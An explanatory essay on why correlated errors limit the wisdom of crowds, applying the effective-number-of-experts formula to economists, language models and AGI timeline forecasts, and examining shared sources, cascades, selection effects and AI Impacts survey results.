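Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained the result geometrically using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's width in that direction. With two equally accurate experts, each past question can be plotted as a point, with one expert's error on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Independent errors form a round cloud. Correlated errors form a cigar-shaped cloud along the diagonal, where both experts are wrong by the same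 amount. A large joint miss can therefore lie well outside the round cloud but inside the cigar-shaped one, so the experts' agreement does much less to rule it out when their errors are correlated. If each expert's errors have a variance of 1, the squared distance to a joint miss of one unit equals the effective number of experts.

The limit applies to averages, but a majority vote can sometimes do better. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a group that sometimes copies a single opinion and otherwise decides independently. Suppose 1,000 voters are each right 60% of the time, and on 30% of questions they all copy one voter. The correlation between any two voters is then 0.3, so by the formula the group is worth 3.3 independent voters. But the majority is right on 60% of the copied questions and almost all the others, or 88% overall, while a majority of three independent voters would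 be right only 65% of the time. A single correlation therefore doesn't fully describe how experts depend on one another.

### When some experts are better than others

The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that it gives a direct ratio of variances only in that case. But Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the formula still holds on average for groups drawn at random from a pool of experts who differ in accuracy, if ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. This compares the group with a randomly chosen expert, so a group that counts as two such experts may still be less accurate than its best member.

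Unequal experts also deserve unequal weights. Suppose Maria's forecasts typically miss by 5 years (σ₁) and Tom's by 10 (σ₂). The most accurate weighted average gives Tom a weight of

(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and gives Maria the rest. If their errors are uncorrelated, Tom's weight is 20%. It falls to zero when ρ reaches σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 here, and at a correlation of 0.8 it is minus one third.

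A negative weight on Tom's forecast makes sense if he tends to make an exaggerated version of Maria's mistakes. Suppose Maria forecasts 2040 and Tom forecasts 2049. At a correlation of 0.8, the nine-year gap is a sign that both forecasts are too late, Maria's by three years on average. The best estimate is therefore 2037, earlier than either forecast. Its typical error is 4.5 years, compared with 5 for Maria alone and 7.2 for a simple average of the two.

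This stops being believable when the correlation is very high. At 0.99, the typical error of the best combination falls to 1.4 years, because Tom's errors are almost exactly twice Maria's and the difference between their forecasts reveals nearly all of her error. Morrison and Schmittlein warned of "bizarre results" in such cases. Nobody could estimate a correlation from real forecasts well enough to rely on this.

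Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probabilities from 15 language models on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and fitted weights to 160 of the questions. Nine models received negative weights. The size of a model's weight was more closely related to the independence of its errors than to its accuracy. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the simple average. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the simple average did worse than that and the weighted combination did barely better. With 15 similar models and only 160 questions, chance could also explain some of the negative weights. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed two decades of research and reported that weights based on estimated correlations had performed poorly in practice, and that ignoring the correlations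 when setting weights was usually better.

### Shared error and individual error

One simple way for every pair of experts to have the same correlation is for each expert's error to be the sum of two parts. The shared error is the same for everyone and has a variance of ρσ². The individual error is each expert's own and has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the average is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

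Averaging reduces only the second term. Averaging two experts removes half of it, and averaging five removes 80%, whatever the correlation. This is why studies of different subjects tend to find that most of the benefit comes from the first few opinions, even when their estimates of its size differ.

Suppose experts' forecasts of the date of AGI typically miss by ten years, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3. The shared error is then typically 5.5 years and the individual error 8.4. Averaging 100 experts' forecasts reduces the individual part to 0.8 years, but the average still typically misses by about 5.5. The standard error calculated from the spread of the answers would be 0.8 years. That is a good measure of how precisely the survey captures what experts believe, but it leaves out most of the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

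The spread of expert forecasts depends only on individual error. If a shared error made every forecast five years too late, the differences between forecasts would not change. Experts who all name dates within a few years of each other could therefore all be nearly right or all badly wrong, and their answers alone don't show which. Surveying more experts doesn't help, because it only measures the same spread more precisely.

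Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the two parts separately. They gave 15 small language models 529 questions that called for rough numerical estimates, and collected 2.5 million answers before any of the models communicated. Each model's answers to a question scattered around a typical answer, and the distance from that typical answer to the truth accounted for about 91% of the variance in the errors. As a result, thirty answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models count as about 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

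The researchers then let teams of models read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within teams had fallen by 93%, but the shared part of the error had changed by less than 1%. Judged by their agreement, the teams would have seemed far more reliable after the debate, although they were hardly more accurate. All the models also erred in the same direction on average, so combining different models did not reduce that bias.

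Wide disagreement among experts is a reasonable warning that a question is hard. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that when professional forecasters disagreed more, their average forecast also tended to be further from the truth. Diebold and colleagues found that economists' errors differed more from one another during recessions, which also tended to catch the whole group by surprise. But even when experts agree closely, the spread of their forecasts does not limit how large their shared error could be.

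### How correlated are people's errors?

The best long record comes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists for quarterly forecasts since 1968. Diebold and colleagues analysed the forecasts of economic growth and inflation up to 2023, when an average survey had 38 participants. For every group size from 1 to 20, they drew 30,000 random groups in each quarter and calculated the average squared error of the groups' mean forecasts.

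| Forecast for the shortest horizon | Error correlation | Squared error with 5 forecasters, relative to one | With 15 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.80 | 84% | 82% |
| Inflation | 0.58 | 66% | 61% |

The correlations were somewhat higher at longer horizons, up to 0.84 for growth and 0.65 for inflation. By the formula, the survey's 38 economists are worth about 1.2 independent ones for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Their errors fitted the model almost perfectly, but this is no evidence that all pairs were equally correlated, because the proof about uneven pools implies that the errors would fit either way. Diebold and colleagues also point out that these results are for typical groups, and that the best group of five can be much more accurate than a random five.

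Such high correlations needn't come from copying, since hardly anyone forecast the collapse in output in early 2020. The measured ρ combines mistakes that different reasoning could have avoided with events nobody could have foreseen. An estimate of the average forecast's error should include both, but a forecaster who wants to know how independently the experts think has to separate them.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) does this for 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams by adjusting for the difficulty of each question and the skill of each person. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. People who had received the same randomly assigned training shared no more errors than people with different training. The questions had a much larger effect than either teams or training. When three forecasters are drawn from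 the most accurate tenth, all three are wrong on 2.95% of questions, about twenty times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent.

In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) reviewed 28 panels, run from Delft University of Technology, in which technical experts answered test questions with known answers on subjects from groundwater to office rents. They recorded whether each expert's best estimate was above or below the true value and tested whether the pattern of overestimates and underestimates could have come from independent experts. They rejected independence in about half of the panels, which they thought might be weaker evidence of dependence than many people had expected.

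The number of test questions seems to explain much of this result. Nine of the ten panels with more than 20 test questions failed the test of independence, compared with three of the sixteen tested panels with fewer questions. Many of the panels with fewer questions may therefore have been just as dependent, but had too little data to show it.

In one of the larger cases, eight experts estimated how material from a nuclear accident would disperse. Their average correlation was 0.55, which would make them worth about 1.7 independent experts. All eight were too low on 8 of the 23 test questions and too high on another 2. If they had been independent, with the same individual tendencies to miss high or low, the expected number of questions on which all eight missed on the same side would have been less than one. Five investment managers who forecast office rents were less dependent, with an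 average correlation of 0.32. These figures account for the direction of each miss but not its size, so the effective numbers of experts are approximate.

Forecasts from mathematical models can be just as redundant. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined case forecasts from dozens of models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) puts the improvement from the combined forecast at 34%, compared with the 97% that unbiased models with uncorrelated errors could have achieved. One cluster of 14 models had an average correlation of 0.86, which makes them worth about 1.15 independent models.

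On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, questions with more forecasters have had somewhat more accurate forecasts. Over 626 questions that resolved within a year, each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower, though the uncertainty interval just includes no improvement. On 163 questions where the site's combined forecast can be tracked as people joined, its average score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Later forecasters had seen more news, which probably explains some of this gain.

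### How correlated are language models' errors?

Forecasters increasingly consult language models, but the answers of three models may be worth less than three independent opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint (Spiro, 2026), compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave a probability for every question, and Spiro subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, to get the error. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77.

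At that correlation, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones (3/2.54). Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's upper limit for any number of models. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

The models answered the questions in 2025, so they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were both right and extremely confident. Without these questions, the mean correlation was 0.78, nearly the same as before, but the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The check would miss any question whose outcome only one or two of the models had learned.

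A more basic problem is that both errors in a pair depend on the same outcome. Suppose two models pick probabilities at random, independently of the question and each other, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If half of the questions resolve yes, the models' errors will still have a correlation of 0.8. So 1.2 is a fair guide to how little averaging improves the Brier score, but weak evidence for Spiro's claim that the three models are practically a single oracle. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, citing earlier research that may not have measured errors in the same way. The economists in the US survey had correlations of up to 0.84.

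Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts shortly before the launch with its forecasts three months later. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the correct answers. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it doesn't settle whether the models had an influence. Metaculus forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.084, were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

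In a third test, Spiro compared human and model biases across five topics, such as health and technology. Before ChatGPT's launch, people overestimated the chance of a yes on much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro attributes this to models learning people's existing biases from their training text. If so, someone who asks a model to check a human forecast is partly getting the same opinion again. But five topics is a very small sample. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, and a change that large could easily be chance.

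These three models are now several generations old, and newer research is mixed. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave 113 Metaculus questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model trained specially for forecasting, then looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable, and leaving out either lowered the team's score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points because its predictions were less like the others'. These differences are small and have no margins of error. The researchers also measured the similarity of the models' predictions rather than their errors, and good forecasters' predictions should be similar.

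Tests with clear right and wrong answers provide better evidence of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Models also make similar mistakes when they grade other systems' work. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 configurations of language models checked product labels. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent checkers. The correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. Using models from several companies therefore helps, but less than it would if their errors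 were independent.

### Applying the formula to a single unresolved question

Each of these correlations comes from a set of questions with known answers, usually dozens or hundreds of questions. When transformative AI will arrive is a single question, and its answer isn't known yet. On a single question, the shared error is one fixed number, the distance between the centre of the experts' opinions and the truth. Anyone can observe how the opinions scatter around that centre, but measuring the shared error requires knowing when transformative AI arrives.

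A correlation taken from other questions may not apply to the one being forecast. Even among the same economists in the same survey, ρ was 0.80 for growth and 0.58 for inflation. The low forecasts of AI test scores in the 2022 tournament suggest a considerable shared error about the speed of progress, but they are weak evidence about errors in forecasting how AI will change the economy.

The record would also have to be long. If two experts' errors on 20 questions have a correlation of 0.3, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below 0 to about 0.65. The upper limit on the effective number of experts could then be as low as 1.5, or there might be no limit. Questions about one subject also tend to be related, so adding more of them helps less than adding unrelated ones would. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) examines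 a widely used method of scoring experts on test questions. If every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

For transformative AI, ρ is an assumption, so it makes sense to try several values. A survey of 1,000 experts is equivalent to about ten independent experts at a correlation of 0.1 and to 1.25 at 0.8. Surveying another thousand similar experts would hardly change either figure, but even a few experts who rely on different evidence could add a good deal of information.

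## How AI forecasters come to share sources

Until AGI arrives, nobody can measure how strongly the errors in AGI forecasts are correlated, but it is possible to check where the forecasters got their opinions. Forecasters who read the same chart, trust the same colleague or work for the same company will tend to make the same mistakes, and their footnotes and job histories often show these connections.

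A small calculation shows how much a common source can matter. Suppose each forecaster gives a weight *w* to one forecast that everyone has seen and the remaining weight to an opinion of their own. If all of these opinions, including the common one, have independent errors of the same typical size, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

ρ = w² / [w² + (1 − w)²]

If forecasters each give a common source 30% of the weight in their forecasts, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.16. At 50%, ρ is 0.5, and the average of any number of these forecasts is no more accurate than the average of two independent forecasts of the same individual accuracy. Each forecaster still gains from the common source, because averaging two independent opinions halves the variance of the error. But the average of a hundred such forecasts has about 25 times the squared error of the average of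 a hundred unmixed opinions.

### Common data: the four-month doubling time

Between April and June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI Futures Project and Anthropic each said that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months. AISI is a government body that tests AI models, and the AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*.

All three figures trace back to METR's time horizons. AISI gave 4.2 months for software engineering as a comparison for its own results on hacking tasks, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes that figure to METR. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "roughly every four months" under the heading "Evidence from the outside world" and contrasts it with an earlier trend of seven months, which was METR's original estimate. The AI Futures Project gave 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1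 2026 Timelines Update*, and its forecasting model uses METR's horizons as a main input.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this faster trend. METR's fits of January 2026 gave doubling times of 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and just under three months for the period since 2024, so "about four months" is one of several readings of METR's data.

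AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds AISI's own measurements on a set of hacking tasks. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, also applied METR's method to hacking, with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the results. The last column below is calculated from the doubling times.

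| Who measured | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2023 | Mostly software | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |

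METR, AISI and Anthropic supply only two sets of measurements, and only METR's gives the four-month figure. Lyptus supplies a third set, but the three are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same companies' models and all compare AI with the time a person needs for a task. They also share a difficulty in measuring the newest models. Help Net Security reports that the two newest models succeeded nearly every time on AISI's longest tasks, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, AISI could not have calculated a reliable horizon. AISI's results make it more believable that progress has sped up, whereas Anthropic's repetition of METR's figure adds almost no evidence.

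A forecaster can also get the same data through another person. When Cotra decided early in 2026 that she had underestimated AI, she based this partly on METR's task set, noting that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the set's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She also cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. For someone who has already used METR's chart, only the browser and the compiler are new evidence.

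### Common models and reports: biological anchors

An older case shows how a single report can spread through a field. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft that estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model. She based her estimates on biological comparisons, which ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up to the total performed over the evolution of animal brains. She then projected improvements in algorithms, the price of computing and the size of budgets to estimate when someone could afford the training. Her best guess was an 18% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. The 2036 figure fell to 2% under her conservative assumptions and rose to 45% under her aggressive ones, so anyone who quoted the 18% was relying heavily on her judgement.

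Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised the evidence on AI timelines in 2021. Three of the items in his summary gave probabilities for particular years:

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
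| Karnofsky's own estimate | Over 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

Karnofsky pointed out that six of the nine pieces in the summary were Open Philanthropy analyses. He also wrote that his best guesses were similar to Cotra's. His agreement was some evidence for her estimate, because he had studied her argument and might have rejected it, but it was not a separate estimate. People at the same organisation could still reach different answers, and Davidson's figure for 2060 is about a quarter of Cotra's. But the organisation chose which questions to study and whom to ask.

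Later work kept the structure of Cotra's report but replaced some of its contents. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" of 2023 dropped the comparison with brains and estimated the computation a model would need to write scientific papers indistinguishable from a scientist's. Epoch then converted this estimate into a date in much the same way as Cotra, and found an even chance of transformative AI by 2033. The two forecasts estimate the required computation independently, but both assume that enough computation will produce transformative AI, so their agreement that it is probably decades away at most is not evidence for that assumption.

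Some people borrowed Cotra's framework much more casually. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests wording for someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the framework, got a median of 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept its assumptions. Most of the reasoning behind that person's date is Cotra's, even though the date looks like a disagreement with her.

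### Deference and information cascades

In October 2022, 91 readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two forums where people discuss AI risk, answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. The organisers also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano and the biological-anchors report, because their views rest on similar assumptions. The respondents chose to take part and may not be typical. Their answers probably understate deference, since it is uncomfortable to admit having no opinion of one's own. One commenter said that even when they thought they had their own view, hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced it.

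The standard economic model of this process is the information cascade, in which people choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own private signal instead of tossing a coin.

Suppose each person's signal is right two times in three. The first person follows their signal, and so does the second, because a contrary signal only balances the first person's choice. If both choose A, the odds in favour of A are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, which outweighs a single signal for B. Once one option leads by two, everyone after therefore chooses it, whatever their own signal.

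If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The chances for each new pair are:

- both right: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9
- both wrong: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9
- one right and one wrong: 4/9, and the process starts again

A cascade is four times as likely to settle on the right answer as on the wrong one, so the group ends up wrong one time in five. (Coin tosses make the second choice less informative, which is why the earlier example gave 71% confidence instead of 80%.) On average, 3.6 people use their own signals before a cascade begins. If 101 people voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The blog The Noisy Channel (2010) works through the same example with marbles drawn from an urn and makes a similar comparison with a group that can see all the marbles.

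A cascade is also easy to break. If someone publishes evidence for B that is as strong as a single signal, the odds for A fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person with a signal for B then finds the evidence balanced and follows their own signal, so people's choices start to reveal their private information again. A long-standing consensus can therefore collapse after modest news, even if everyone in it was reasoning correctly.

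Real people fit the model only loosely. In laboratory games with 40 players in a row, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 sequences, partly because players sometimes trusted their own signals when, under the theory, they should not have. AI forecasters also usually publish a probability or a year instead of choosing between two options. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that finely graded choices can prevent cascades, because even a small change in belief changes the choice. This works only if readers can separate a forecaster's own opinion from the earlier ones mixed into it. A published median of 2035 might be one person's independent impression or an average of three other people's dates.

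*Broad timelines* quotes a forecaster who usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". The forecaster adds that their views come from talking to many people and are hard to disentangle.

### What happens when people see one another's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested milder influence in the laboratory. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. Students earned money for estimates close to the truth, so they had no financial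 reason to conform.

When students could see other people's estimates, the range of estimates narrowed sharply, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth was more often near the edge of that range, where someone relying on the group would be less likely to look for it. The students also became more confident.

A rule the researchers cite helps explain this. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 80 and 130. Their average is 90, and the range of their guesses includes the truth. After talking, they say 85, 90 and 95. The average is still 90, so the group is no more accurate, and the range no longer includes the truth. But each person is closer to the truth than before, which may be why people feel more confident.

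Later research makes the result look less general. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports online experiments in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Seeing other people's answers improved group estimates when influence was spread evenly and worsened them when it was concentrated in a few people, according to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) reports that estimates improved by similar amounts whether people saw everyone's answers or only an average.

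Even concentrated influence sometimes helps. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants in all. When the first estimates followed a bell curve, groups did better with evenly spread influence. When most guesses were low and a few were enormous, groups did better if some people had more influence than others, because a plain average gave too much weight to the enormous guesses. In Lorenz's experiment, for example, first guesses of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the true figure was 184. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already concluded from a mathematical model that one can't say whether influence helps or harms a group without knowing how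 diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

Forecasts of AGI have both complications. Some dates are a few years away and others centuries, so a simple average is a poor summary, and the forum survey suggests that a few people have a great deal of influence. That influence helps if those people are closer to the truth than everyone else, which the experimenters could check against Swiss statistics but nobody can yet check for AGI. The safer lesson from Zurich is that the range of estimates narrowed whether or not the group became more accurate, so forecasters whose dates have moved closer together have not necessarily learned anything.

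### Who becomes an AI forecaster

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, or on its risks, than people who expect it in a century. Members of a field can therefore agree because of who chose to join it. Suppose 100 equally well-informed people consider the question, and 30 conclude that AGI will probably arrive within twenty years. If half of those 30 join the field and only one in ten of the others do, the field has 22 members, and 15 of them (68%) expect AGI soon. A minority view in the original group has become the majority view among specialists, even though nobody copied anyone or changed their mind.

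Published forecasts are consistent with this. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, compares groups that used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave a 25% chance by about 2029. Selection could explain the gap, but so could Samotsvety's greater knowledge of AI or the timing of its forecast, which it made in 2023, after ChatGPT had surprised nearly everyone. The comparison can't separate these causes. Groups can also share members. Eli Lifland helped to lead Samotsvety and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so a reader who counts both as separate opinions partly counts him twice.

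Selection also affects who remains among the sceptics. A researcher who becomes convinced that language models will lead to AGI may leave a university for a company that builds them, which makes the remaining academics more sceptical on average. People who think AGI is remote also seldom spend months studying when it will arrive, so their shared opinion may reflect little more than a first impression, and it would probably be the same whether or not the detailed arguments were sound. Because sceptics seldom publish dates, lists of dated forecasts tend to leave them out. A researcher who compiled such a list in 2024 noticed that the forecasters they had found first mostly expected AI early, and added Robin Hanson to represent the other side.

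The best test of selection would be to have people with no prior interest in the question study it at length, then see what they conclude. The 2022 tournament came close to this, and its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, which suggests that the specialists' arguments persuade mainly people already inclined to accept them. But the superforecasters also predicted AI test scores less accurately than the specialists did, so their resistance doesn't clearly show that the arguments are weak. People who changed their minds after entering the field are also informative, because they didn't enter it on account of the opinion they now hold.

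### Commercial and professional incentives

In January 2025 the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI within two to five years. 80,000 Hours notes that they have reason to hype their work and raise money, but also that they know most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. However, a chief executive might make much the same prediction whether or not AGI was coming that soon. Suppose one would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it was coming and 80% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and three such predictions together raise the odds by a factor of only 1.4, even if the executives never speak to one another. A forecast against the speaker's interests, such as a long timeline from a company raising money on a short one, would be much more informative.

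Incentives also affect people with nothing to sell. A forecaster who makes the same mistake as all their colleagues loses less reputation than one who is wrong alone, and Bikhchandani and colleagues list reputation among the reasons people may behave alike without having learned from one another. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports an experiment whose results are consistent with this. In AI safety, where a few funders and employers support much of the work, incentives probably favour taking short timelines seriously. In parts of academia, a researcher can build a reputation by showing that a celebrated system is less capable than it appears. Neither incentive is evidence that an opinion is false, but both make agreement within the group more likely, whether or not the opinion is true.

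### The same AI assistants

Forecasters who ask the same assistant to find sources, summarise reports or suggest a starting probability may lose their independence without knowing it. Under the formula for a common source, if two people each give the same assistant's estimate a quarter of the weight, their errors have a correlation of 0.1. At half the weight, the correlation is 0.5. Switching to a different assistant helps less than it appears to, because language models often make the same mistakes.

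An AI assistant's summary can influence forecasters even if the assistant never gives a number. The EA Forum has posted automatically generated summaries under its articles, including a review of AI timeline forecasts. Readers who rely on such a summary all see the evidence with the same emphasis and the same omissions. The effect on their forecasts is unknown. Spiro's comparison of Metaculus forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch was too small to detect a modest effect, and people now use assistants far more than in early 2023.

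### Common conclusions from good evidence

Forecasters can agree without copying or selection, because people who look at the same facts ought to reach similar conclusions. Every group in the 80,000 Hours review brought its estimates forward in recent years, despite differences in skill, incentives and interest in AI. The simplest explanation is that they all saw AI improve faster than they had expected. If so, their agreement is a response to real evidence, which deserves full weight but should be counted only once, not once for each group.

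One way to tell good shared evidence from repetition is to see how forecasters respond when a source changes. When METR corrected its modelling error in early 2026, anyone quoting METR had a reason to revise their figures, but AISI had no reason to revise its own hacking results. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. People who moved with her were responding to evidence if they could name the developments that changed their minds, rather than deferring to her by naming only Cotra.

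When forecasters make the same arbitrary choice, that is another clue that they share a source. METR's data support doubling times of about three, four or six months, depending on the starting year, so the data alone don't explain why several organisations chose four. They may have copied one another, or each may have had good reasons to avoid the extremes. Readers could tell which if the organisations published their working.

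The most useful question about a source is whether it could have given a different result from the others. For a while, AISI's hacking tests did. In November 2025 they gave a doubling time of eight months, meaning slower growth than METR's long-run trend. Newer models later brought the estimate down to 4.7 months, which was evidence of faster progress from a test that AISI had not designed to show it.

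## What surveys and joint statements of AI experts show

Surveying thousands of researchers may reduce reliance on a few influential forecasters, since most respondents have never met and all answer alone. But a headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" also depends on who replied, how the organisers worded the question and how they combined the answers into one date. Wording alone can move the date by decades, and inviting more people doesn't correct this.

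### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 authors and paid people for replying. To avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those invited took part.

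In principle, a 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If half of the respondents expect a milestone before a certain year, the share among everyone invited could be from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the 85% who did not respond think. The extremes are not believable. AI Impacts points out that 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster (5%) as everyone else.

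A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* still suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey. The 5% result is a fairly good answer to the charge that worried people produced the high risk estimates, but it is little help in judging whether the forecast dates are biased. The known bias in the dates arises because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner. A more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

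The fourth survey came out in September 2026, 21 months after participants answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, lists 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new systems first, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

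### Two questions about nearly the same event

In each survey, the team asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others, chosen at random, about "full automation of labor", which requires machines that could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The dates below are for a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

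| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation therefore can't become feasible later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents have always put it more than half a century later. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should hold similar opinions. If the 2023 respondents had seen both questions and given consistent dates, at least one of those dates would differ from the published one by more than 34 years.

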